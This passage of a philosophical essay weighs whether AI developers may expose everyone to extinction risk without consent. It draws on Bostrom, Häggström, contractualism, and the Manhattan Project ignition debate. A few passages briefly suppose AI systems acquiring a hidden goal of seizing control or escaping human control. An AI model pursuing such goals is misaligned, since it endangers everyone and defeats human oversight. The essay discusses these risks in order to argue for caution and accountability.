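| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
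| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

In this version, money can raise well-being only up to a limit, so unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does. Halving the death rate justifies far more, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life, unlike extra money, don't lose their value as people get richer.

Jones and Bostrom both find that people who want to live much longer could rationally accept a large risk. But on Jones's figures, a developer that expects its system to make people rich without making them live much longer could justify a risk of a few per cent at most, and many of the estimates developers have given are higher. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) likewise found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who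 value their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks, which is a reason to worry about leaving the decision to a few executives.

### Who would get the extra years

In Bostrom's models, everyone who survives the launch gets the new medicine immediately. He mentions that some countries and individuals might benefit more than others, but leaves this out of the calculation. That omission matters a great deal, because an average can rise steeply when only a few people gain.

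Suppose that after a successful launch one person in ten lives for another 1,400 years and the other nine live the 40 they would have had anyway. The average is then 176 years, and under the simple model, launching is worthwhile at any risk up to 77%. Yet nine people out of ten would have faced that risk and gained nothing. This could happen if the treatments were too expensive for most people, or if whoever controlled the system did not want to share it. Some survivors might be worse off than the dead, if the launch left them under a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Bostrom points out that a badly aligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and treats this as a reason to tolerate a higher risk of misalignment, but it is a reason to tolerate a lower risk if the survivors' lives would be bad enough.

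People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would give them good reason to wait. In his model, the best pause for a system that already exists and carries a 50% risk rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the ordinary death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 a year, and to 14.9 years if the discount rate is also halved. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, and his main results assume there won't be one. When readers objected, he replied that research on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, a developer who wants to save the dying could start by using the AI it has for medical research, which would bring some of the benefit without the gamble.

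### What people want besides longer lives

Häggström's broader complaint is that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. A defender could say that people are confused about their own interests, but then someone else would be gambling with their lives for their own good. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

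Many people want their children to outlive them and the world to go on. Bostrom accepts that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks grandchildren's love for their grandparents roughly cancels this out. His argument covers only how long living people survive, not the wish that there should be grandchildren at all or that anyone should remember us. Bostrom told his critics that a wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis that counts future generations, which he has not written. But living people have this wish now, and a person-affecting view can count what they want for the future as well as what happens to them.

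A little concern for later generations would change the answer considerably. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that only lifespan counts. Launching after 9.4 years gives people a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk of extinction would fall from 19% to 6%.

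Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy". Häggström calls the person-affecting restriction a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions others will act on. He worries that AI executives such as Dario Amodei will take the paper as encouragement. Bostrom states the restriction in his abstract and explains it early on, so careful readers should notice it, but the surgery comparison is much easier to remember.

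### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. A launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone therefore counts the same as one that is certain to kill a fifth of humanity, about 1.6 billion people, and gives everyone else a very long life. Hardly anyone would allow a company to kill a fifth of humanity for that benefit. On the further-loss view, the launch that risks killing everyone is even worse, since it might leave nobody at all. Jones acknowledges the same feature in his model and says treating extinction as worse could lead to more cautious limits.

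A reader asked Bostrom about a version of this case in which 97% of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. He replied that killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were identical. He added that survivors and victims would be very unequal in the reader's case, whereas in an extinction everyone would have the same fate.

The first reply may help a government that is deciding whether to ban other people's research. It helps a developer much less, because the developer would be the one launching the system. Bostrom's models count a death caused by the launch the same as a death from disease that the launch could have prevented. Anyone who thinks killing people is worse than failing to save them should want the developer to wait longer than his figures suggest, even if only people now alive matter.

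## Exposing everyone to a risk they have not accepted

Bostrom worked out whether a gamble on superintelligence could be good for people but did not discuss whether they had agreed to it. Häggström approaches agreement through an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back seat with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you would decline.

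Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model, and he lists three differences:

- The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe for a new AI system.
- The taxi puts four lives at stake and the AI system eight billion, although the system might also do far more good than saving five minutes.
- The driver asks first. Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

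Häggström thinks all of these differences make Altman's duty of restraint stricter than the driver's. The effect of the second is less clear than he suggests, because larger benefits normally justify larger risks. A passenger who refuses the jump to save five minutes might agree to it if a relative were dying and the hospital was across the canal. The failure to ask people whether they accept the risk is harder to excuse. They also can't escape it the way a taxi passenger can by getting out before the bridge.

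### A right that would forbid driving

If the driver jumped without asking, he would seem to violate his passengers' right not to be put in danger. The political philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of harm is enough to violate such a right. If any chance is enough, almost nothing is permitted. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a person who drives in your town slightly raises your risk of dying, so your right would forbid her to drive there. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

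If people have a right only against the harm itself, a driver who jumps the gap and lands safely has wronged nobody. Hansson gives the example of an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but most people would still say she acted wrongly. The physicists of the Manhattan Project took a similar gamble with everyone's lives in July 1945. They thought it very unlikely that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they had not completely ruled it out. We now know it could not have happened, but they didn't know that, so it cannot have justified their decision. A right that applies only after the harm has occurred would also be useless against extinction, because nobody would remain to claim it.

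An obvious compromise is to apply the right only above a certain probability. Nozick did not find this credible, because people who believe in such rights usually think that stealing even a pin violates them. If they set no minimum for the size of a harm, it is hard to see why they should set one for its probability. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) concludes that the problem looks fatal for a right against risk unless someone can adequately explain the threshold.

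Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, proposes rethinking risk instead of rights. Besides asking how probable a harm is, we can ask how abnormal things would have to be for it to happen. When a careful driver kills someone, something abnormal has usually happened, such as a brake failure. If someone fires a gun with a million chambers and one bullet at a stranger, the stranger's death is very improbable, but nothing has to go wrong for it to happen. An AI catastrophe could resemble either case. If ordinary training tends to give systems goals that nobody intended, as many alignment researchers fear, then a catastrophe, like the shooting death, might not require any malfunction.

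### Compensation and fair exchange

Nozick considered allowing people to put others at risk as long as they compensate anyone they harm. Something like this already applies to driving, which is one reason drivers carry insurance. Nozick saw that this rule would leave many people living in fear, and that those who escaped harm would not be compensated for their fear.

A developer can't compensate people after everyone is dead, so it would have to pay them in advance. Even at $7 million per statistical life, the low figure that Shulman and Thornley used for Americans, a 1% risk of death comes to $70,000 per person. For eight billion people that is $560 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. The developer could reduce the bill by using lower figures in poor countries, but that would treat poorer people's lives as worth less. Payment also wouldn't make the exchange voluntary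 for people who hadn't agreed to it.

Hansson starts from the assumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, and he asks when other people may override it. He arrives at an answer by improving a rule until it no longer has unacceptable results:

1. A person may impose a risk if the total benefits are greater. This would let a factory endanger its neighbours to enrich people who live elsewhere.
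2. The benefit must go to the person at risk. This would forbid nearly all traffic, since a stranger's driving does nothing for me.
3. People may exchange the same risk. You may endanger me by driving if I may do the same to you. But this doesn't cover someone who lives beside a factory whose products she never uses.
4. People may exchange different risks. She may use the products of another factory, which endangers someone who buys from hers. But this would allow a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be alone.
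5. The exchange must also be fair.

The final rule permits a risk only if it is part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person who bears it. Hansson calls this a preliminary proposal. Under this rule, a company has to give sufficient reasons why the particular person exposed should bear the risk, not just argue that the risk is acceptable in general.

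The rule would forbid an AI launch that gave very long lives to only one person in ten, because most people would bear the risk without benefiting. Developers and the public also don't exchange risks as drivers do. A farmer in Malawi cannot expose the managers of an AI company to a similar danger. The managers would die in the catastrophe too, but sharing the danger gives the farmer nothing in return for bearing it.

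Traffic also kills people in fairly predictable numbers, so a society can count the deaths, decide whether the benefits are worth it and change the rules. Hansson notes that the risks of nuclear war and other threats to human life on that scale do not average out over many decisions. A developer could still satisfy his rule by showing that everyone would get a fair share of large enough benefits, although the rule doesn't specify how large a risk those benefits would justify.

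### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. When the act is risky, they must decide whether to consider each person's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view) or how things turn out for each person (the *ex post* view). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save them all but permanently paralyses one leg in each child. The other gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying.

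If doctors use the riskier vaccine, about 1,000 children will die. On the ex post view, a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the doctors should choose the vaccine that paralyses. On the ex ante view, a 0.1% risk of death is a lighter burden than the certainty of a paralysed leg, so they should choose the riskier vaccine. Frick supports the ex ante view by imagining that only one child, Ann, is ill. Anyone who cared about her would accept the 0.1% risk. The same is true of every other child, so the doctors can tell each child that they did what was best for her.

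James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they consider outcomes, they have trouble justifying most public policy, since almost any large project harms someone. If they consider only prospects, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, suggests counting both the harms that occur and the risks that people have to live with.

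Rüger's own objection is that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either fire at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 stronger boxes, whose occupants will survive with permanent but fairly minor disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. But if the glass is opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of dying if the villain fires at the weak box. On Rüger's figures, this is a smaller expected loss than the very likely disfigurement if he fires at the others, so the ex ante view lets the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make a moral difference.

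This objection fails in the case of extinction, because we know who the victims would be. But the ex ante view could also permit a launch that nobody had agreed to. If superintelligence raised everyone's life expectancy, as it does in some of Bostrom's models, a developer could tell each person what the doctors tell Ann. The vaccine example makes this sound more reasonable than it is, because the patients are children who cannot decide for themselves and will certainly die without treatment. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however much the operation would benefit her.

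Frick's defence also depends on how much the person in charge has tried to find out about the risk. He thinks doctors may rely on the general odds when testing each child would cost too much. Much of the uncertainty about a trained AI system is likewise about existing facts, since the system either already has dangerous goals or doesn't. A developer that skipped a test it could afford could not justify releasing the system by citing the general odds.

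### Eight billion separate risks or one shared risk

Suppose a new technology exposes each of eight billion people to a 1% risk of death. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, the number of deaths will almost certainly be within 30,000 of 80 million. If the risk is shared, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. In both cases, each person's risk is 1% and the expected number of deaths is 80 million.

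The cases differ in how widely the number of deaths can vary. For *N* people who each face a risk *p*, the expected number of deaths is *Np* in both cases. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the expected number, is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)) for separate risks and *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a shared one. Here, those are about 8,900 and 800 million deaths. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call a risk more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected deaths but a wider spread. They call a preference for the narrower spread catastrophe aversion.

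| What someone counts | Which is worse | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | Neither | Both average 80 million |
| Deaths and survivors' grief | Separate risks | Only they leave people to mourn |
| Deaths and the end of humanity as a further loss | The shared risk | Only it could leave nobody |
| Deaths, with an aversion to catastrophe | The shared risk | The deaths would all come together |
| Each person's prospects (ex ante contractualism) | Neither | Everyone faces a 1% risk |
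| The strongest complaint afterwards (ex post contractualism) | Separate risks | Some people are practically certain to die |

People often react more strongly when many deaths happen at once. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, notes that Austria held two days of national mourning after 155 people died in the Kaprun train accident, while 552 road deaths in one year caused no such reaction. Someone who maximizes expected value and counts every death equally gives no extra weight to deaths that happen at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a criticism of maximizing expected value, since it seems reasonable to take extra care to avoid large disasters.

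One reason for the extra care is that a large disaster does harm beyond the deaths it causes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would give priority to the first danger. He thinks that losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. This makes sense if the survivors would have to live in a ruined country. But extinction leaves no survivors, so this reason does not by itself show that extinction is the worst disaster. That conclusion also depends on seeing the end of humanity as a loss separate from the deaths.

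People may even prefer to share a risk. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective. If each takes a different aircraft, one will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, each still has a one-in-four chance of dying, but there is almost no chance that any of them will be bereaved. The American president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately so that one can govern if the other dies. Someone who thinks of humanity as a family may prefer a shared risk, but someone who thinks humanity has something to carry on should prefer separate risks.

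*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses ex post contractualism using a case in which a government has only two ways to stop a disaster. It can cause Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, to lose a leg, or it can expose each of California's 40 million residents to a one-in-40-million risk of death. In one version of the case, a giant roulette wheel is certain to kill exactly one Californian. In another, a gas has a one-in-40-million chance of killing them all. The expected number of deaths is one in both versions.

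An ex post contractualist can say that the wheel is certain to kill someone, and that this death matters more than Bob's leg. With the gas, nobody has a complaint stronger than a one-in-40-million risk of death, which is about as serious as the risks people take when they cross a road or use a gas stove. So the government should release the gas to save Bob's leg. To avoid this conclusion, the contractualist would have to add up the Californians' small complaints, which the theory was designed not to do. Steuwer regards this as a problem for the ex post view, although his own ex ante theory permits the wheel as well.

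A contractualist could reply that someone who dies in an extinction has a stronger complaint, since she also loses her children and any hope that her work will last. But if each person faced the risk separately, a survivor would lose about one in a hundred of the people she knows. People could reasonably disagree about which kind of risk they would rather face.

Surveys don't show that most people share Sunstein's priorities. In 13 of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, respondents preferred the more catastrophic option. In three they preferred the less catastrophic one, and three were mixed. Respondents may have preferred the more catastrophic option partly because it offered a chance that nobody would die. However, the questions were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 people, so the results are poor evidence of what people think about extinction.

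Someone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction may have to accept less equality. A refuge with room for 10,000 people, for example, would make extinction less likely but leave everyone else outside. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one will die. If each instead faces an independent 50% risk, they are equal, but there is a 25% chance that both die. The economist Ralph Keeney proved that equality and avoiding catastrophe always conflict in this way when risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends his result to linked risks.

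### Why everyone cannot have a veto

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient who understands the risks can refuse treatment. Häggström doubts that this idea can govern technologies that affect everyone, because each person would have a veto. If one person in a billion refused, eight people could stop a project everyone else wanted. Hansson points out that if everyone had a veto over every risk, you could stop me from driving and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. A majority vote avoids the deadlock, but Hansson doesn't think we should call it informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

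A veto limited to acts that could kill everyone would let ordinary life continue, because very few people do such things, but it would still need a minimum probability. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. A veto also favours leaving things as they are, so it is not neutral between people who fear AI and people who need it. A dying woman who hopes that AI will cure her could not use a veto to make a company go ahead. This bias may be acceptable, because most people think a person has a stronger claim not to be killed than to be rescued.

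Some philosophers replace actual consent with what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought that people in a similar situation would choose whatever gave them the highest expected well-being. Harsanyi's choosers might accept a gamble on AI that made people better off on average. It is less clear what Rawls's choosers would do, because people will die young of disease if developers wait and may die young in a catastrophe if they don't. As Hansson argues, if everyone agrees only because they all follow the same rule for choosing under uncertainty, the justification comes from that rule and the agreement adds little to it.

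### What collective consent could mean

Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, suggests that the closest comparison may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. One country could do this and change the weather for everyone, including people who objected and could not escape it. Its supporters also present it as protection against another danger, as some AI developers do with their own work. But a government that sprayed particles would at least claim to act for the public. It could also stop if things went badly, although stopping suddenly might be harmful too, whereas a company may not be able to withdraw a superintelligence after releasing it.

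Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent, even though individual consent is impossible. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition was met. He adds that people would have a claim to be consulted even without a danger of extinction, because the companies' plans would transform work and the rest of society even if nothing went wrong.

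An election in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, would still give only about 4% of the people at risk a say. An international treaty could cover many more, but some of the governments that signed it would not represent their citizens, and countries that stayed out would face the same danger. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens could study the evidence for weeks, which voters rarely do. It could give good advice, but a few hundred people have no obvious authority to accept a risk of death for everyone else. Small children and future generations could not take part in any of these.

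A majority vote also isn't enough to justify putting the minority at risk. If 51% of people voted to accept a 10% risk of extinction in return for cheap entertainment, the other 49% would have good reason to object. Hansson's rule suggests that a vote could justify the risk only if everyone exposed to it benefits and the benefits are fair. Under those conditions, collective consent could settle reasonable disagreements about how much risk to accept.

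Opinion polls are a much weaker substitute. Häggström sees signs of a "silent majority" in the West in favour of slowing down, citing press reports that Americans rejected smarter-than-human AI in 2023 and that the British public wanted stricter rules than its government did in 2025. Such polls make it hard for a company to claim that people have tacitly agreed to its plans. But they don't show what people would accept after hearing the arguments, and people who want stricter rules may not want a ban. They also don't measure opinion in the rest of the world.

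The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 78% preferred the gamble. Voters in a referendum might therefore answer very differently if asked about a 95% chance of ending disease than if asked about a 5% chance of killing everyone.

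### Weak claims to rescue and stronger claims against danger

The contractualist focus on individuals can also make preventing extinction look less urgent. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a Rethink Priorities report by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, compares donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with ones that slightly reduce the risk of extinction. It assumes the ex ante view, on which the strength of a person's claim to help depends on how much the help would improve her prospects.

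Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, while 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's, but not both. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation, and helping Amy would save half a life. Fischer and his co-author think a contractualist should probably help Amy, because her claim is fifty times stronger than anyone else's and the weaker claims cannot be combined to outweigh it.

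A project that lowered the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 would benefit each living person only very slightly. Possible future people would have even weaker claims, since any particular one of them will almost certainly never exist. Even for a given couple, which child is born depends on which of some two trillion sperm meets which of about 350,000 eggs. Fischer and his co-author conclude that contractualists should generally prefer to fund bednets. They concede that the answer changes if the risk that AI will kill people now alive is high enough and a donor can do enough to reduce it.

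Their argument concerns donors choosing between people who face dangers the donors did not create. Money that buys a bednet for one child cannot also protect someone else. But a developer that refrains from releasing a dangerous system removes that danger for everyone. People who wanted the system's benefits may object, but they would be complaining that the developer didn't help them, whereas people exposed to a released system could complain that the developer put their lives at risk. Fischer and his co-author also say that causing harm seems harder to justify than failing to prevent it.

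Intentions matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts throwing a brick from a tall building at someone below with throwing it without checking whether anyone is there. AI developers don't intend to hurt anyone, but those who have publicly warned of extinction can't claim that they failed to consider the risk.

The difference between endangering people and failing to rescue them matters little when the danger is tiny. A release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cause 8,000 deaths in expectation, but each person's complaint would be slight, and a modest benefit to everyone might outweigh it. Ex ante contractualism therefore gives only weak grounds for objecting to the very small risks that count as most serious in expected-value arguments. It gives much stronger grounds for objecting to risks of 1% or 10%, which are closer to the figures some developers have given.

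### How far the complaint depends on survival

Suppose a system exposed half the world's population to a 1% risk of death and left the other half safe. Each person in danger would have the same complaint as before, that a company had exposed her to a serious risk without her agreement. She might also complain that the safe half would enjoy the benefits without the danger. She doesn't need to mention the survival of humanity, and on Finneron-Burns's version of contractualism, extinction would not strengthen her case, apart from what it meant to living people.

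Extinction still makes the risk harder to justify, because it removes much of what makes imposed risks acceptable elsewhere. We let people drive partly because victims or their families can receive compensation, and because a government can change the rules when too many people die. Neither is possible after an extinction. A developer therefore has more reason to get people's agreement beforehand and to make sure that the benefits are fair. This strengthens the ordinary duty not to endanger people rather than creating a new kind of duty. The risk that an AI system would leave everyone alive under a tyranny nobody could remove strengthens that duty in the same way, because the tyranny's subjects could neither get compensation nor change the rules.

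## How much risk is tolerable, and who must prove safety

A duty not to endanger people must allow some risk, since a ban on all risk would forbid driving. Häggström would not object if his taxi driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of killing everyone in the car, and he would hardly worry about an AI system with the same chance of ending civilization. He won't name the highest risk he would accept, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

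### Aaronson's 2%

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, named a limit in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang and why anything exists. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

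Häggström gives a different reason for the 2%, which is that other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Aaronson does hope for that kind of help in the same post, but he defines the Faust parameter as the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge. The reason matters, because a 2% risk of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Few people would let a scientist take that risk to answer questions about the Big Bang, whereas protection from other catastrophes would at least benefit the people at risk.

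Some readers mistook the 2% for a forecast. About two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was only a risk he would accept. He then forecast about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central role in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, so he favoured continuing the research "with extreme caution". In *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that he had reached the forecast by a "rigorous Bayesian methodology". He had taken the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might: √(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022. A forecast that close to the limit leaves no margin for error, and one made this way could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

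A fixed limit also ignores what a developer could achieve by waiting. If another year of work would reduce a 2% risk to 1%, it would prevent 80 million expected deaths, which is more than die in a year from all causes. The developer should therefore wait, even though the risk is within Aaronson's limit.

People also disagree about the limit. If each company follows its own, the company with the highest limit determines how much risk everyone faces. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes a related problem called the unilateralist's curse. When any of several parties can act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides, even if all the others think the act is a mistake. The parties can avoid this by voting or by using the median estimate. In March 1939, for example, the physicists Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed whether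 to publish papers on the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to abide by the majority, which was against it.

### How the risk adds up over many releases

If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, the company will presumably accept it again for the next, and its rivals will accept it for theirs. Häggström warns that after a few dozen such releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release has a probability *p* of causing extinction and the risks are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* releases does so is

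1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each release carries a risk *p* of 2%, the total risk is 18% after 10 releases and 51% after 35. To keep the total for 35 releases down to 2%, the risk of each release would have to be below about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

A limit on tolerable risk therefore has to cover all the companies' releases together. Suppose people decided to accept a 1% risk of extinction from AI over the next century, and companies released 50 major systems a year. That makes 5,000 releases, so each could carry a risk of only about two in a million.

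The formula treats each release as an independent risk, which is a bad assumption if the systems might all share the same flaw. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the industry's standard training method gives every sufficiently powerful system a hidden goal of seizing control. If the method has this flaw, the first such system kills everyone. If it doesn't, all the systems are safe. The total risk is then 2%, whether companies release one powerful system or 35.

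The truth is probably in between, since systems share some flaws and not others. Each safe release is some evidence that the shared method works, but not much if the system was too weak to take control, because the flaw would not have shown. If each new system is more capable and more dangerous than the last, the total risk could also rise faster than the formula implies. People will always look back on an unbroken record of survival, however high the risk was, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction.

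### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb also had to decide how much risk of ending humanity was acceptable. In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer led a group of physicists studying possible bomb designs in Berkeley, California. Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. The group also worried about nitrogen fusing with hydrogen from water vapour (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

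Oppenheimer travelled by train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to the magazine Nautilus, a 1959 article reported that he had decided the project should continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. If that report is accurate, Aaronson's limit is more than 6,000 times as high as Compton's, although Compton feared that Nazi Germany might get the bomb first.

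The physicists had to work out whether fusion in burning air would supply energy faster than hot electrons radiated it away as X-rays, which pass easily through air. If it did not, the reaction could not spread. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that the chance of a runaway reaction was very low. Ord writes that the calculations convinced even Teller that it was impossible. But Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out a runaway reaction. They went ahead with the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945.

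Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote the physicists' best-known report on the question in 1946, after the test, though Häggström gives the impression that it was written before. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen would react, and still found that energy losses always exceeded energy gains. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor".

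The report's safety factor shrank at higher temperatures, which much larger bombs might reach. Teller and his colleagues also mentioned a distant possibility of the atmosphere burning in some less simple way. They concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental evidence made further work "highly desirable". In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a specially built accelerator to measure the reactions, and found that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed. The laboratory did not tell the experimenters directly why anyone wanted the measurements.

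So a handful of scientists had decided on everyone's behalf that the risk was small enough. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the scientists had reason to hope for a reassuring answer because their country wanted the bomb. Ord doubts that a single nation, let alone a few scientists, had the right to decide whether the checks were thorough enough.

Ord also questions how far anyone should have trusted the calculations. When American scientists tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954, it was three times as powerful as they had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion by then. A calculated risk of three in a million is not very reassuring if there is a 1% chance of a serious mistake in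 the calculation.

Ord suggests that the project should have asked a "red team" to make the strongest possible case against going ahead, and a second group of scientists to study the problem independently. An AI company could do both. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, and three of his students want companies to calculate the probability that an advanced system would escape human control, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

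That calculation would be much harder than the one about the atmosphere. The physicists knew which reaction they were worried about and could deliberately overestimate its rate to be safe. AI researchers have no comparable equation for what a system will do, so their result would depend heavily on judgement. The calculation could still be useful, because the company would have to state its assumptions and outsiders could challenge them.

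The bomb tests also illustrate why risks may be partly shared and partly independent. The Trinity test showed that a bomb of that size would not ignite the atmosphere, so repeating it would not have posed the same risk. But scientists had to reconsider the question when they planned underwater explosions and bombs up to a thousand times more powerful. A large jump in AI capabilities could likewise make earlier experience a poor guide.

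A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites this precedent to argue that political leaders have a duty to listen when the scientists building a technology warn that it threatens humanity.

### Weak and strong forms of precaution

The precautionary principle is a rule for dangers that science does not yet understand well, and people have mostly applied it to the environment. In its weak form, it holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying protective measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses a weak version that applies when waiting could have irreversible consequences. This version would allow a government to require safety tests before anyone had proved that an AI system was dangerous. It is hard to object to, but it doesn't settle how strict the measures should be.

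The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe. The usual objection is that this forbids everything. A new vaccine might have unknown side effects, but withholding it might let an epidemic spread. Releasing an advanced AI system might kill people, but delaying it might deprive others of a cure. Nobody can show that either choice is safe, so the strong form forbids both.

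In practice, people who appeal to the strong form tend to overlook the danger of avoiding what they fear. Aaronson accuses opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s of this mistake. He says they feared meltdowns and radioactive waste, and helped make nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel and worsened climate change. If he is right, their caution did great harm. But people can change their energy policy after a nuclear accident, so the example is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

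A narrower version applies the strong rule only to acts that might cause extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. This usually removes the contradiction. A delay may lead to many deaths, but the survivors can end it whenever they like, so it isn't irreversible in the way extinction is.

The contradiction would return if delay also increased the risk of extinction, for example because advanced AI could have prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war. We would then have to compare the two risks. Figures that Shulman and Thornley took from Ord put the combined risk of global catastrophe from engineered pandemics and nuclear war at about 8% over a century, or roughly 0.08% a year. Even if AI could remove that risk completely, and the catastrophes were equally bad, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 0.08 percentage points. A developer that puts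 the risk from AI at 10% would need only a small improvement in safety to justify the wait.

The narrower version also needs a minimum standard of evidence. Otherwise, anyone could stop a project by inventing a story in which it ends the world. One reasonable standard is that critics must describe a mechanism that competent people take seriously and cannot readily rule out. Teller's fear about the atmosphere met this standard in 1942.

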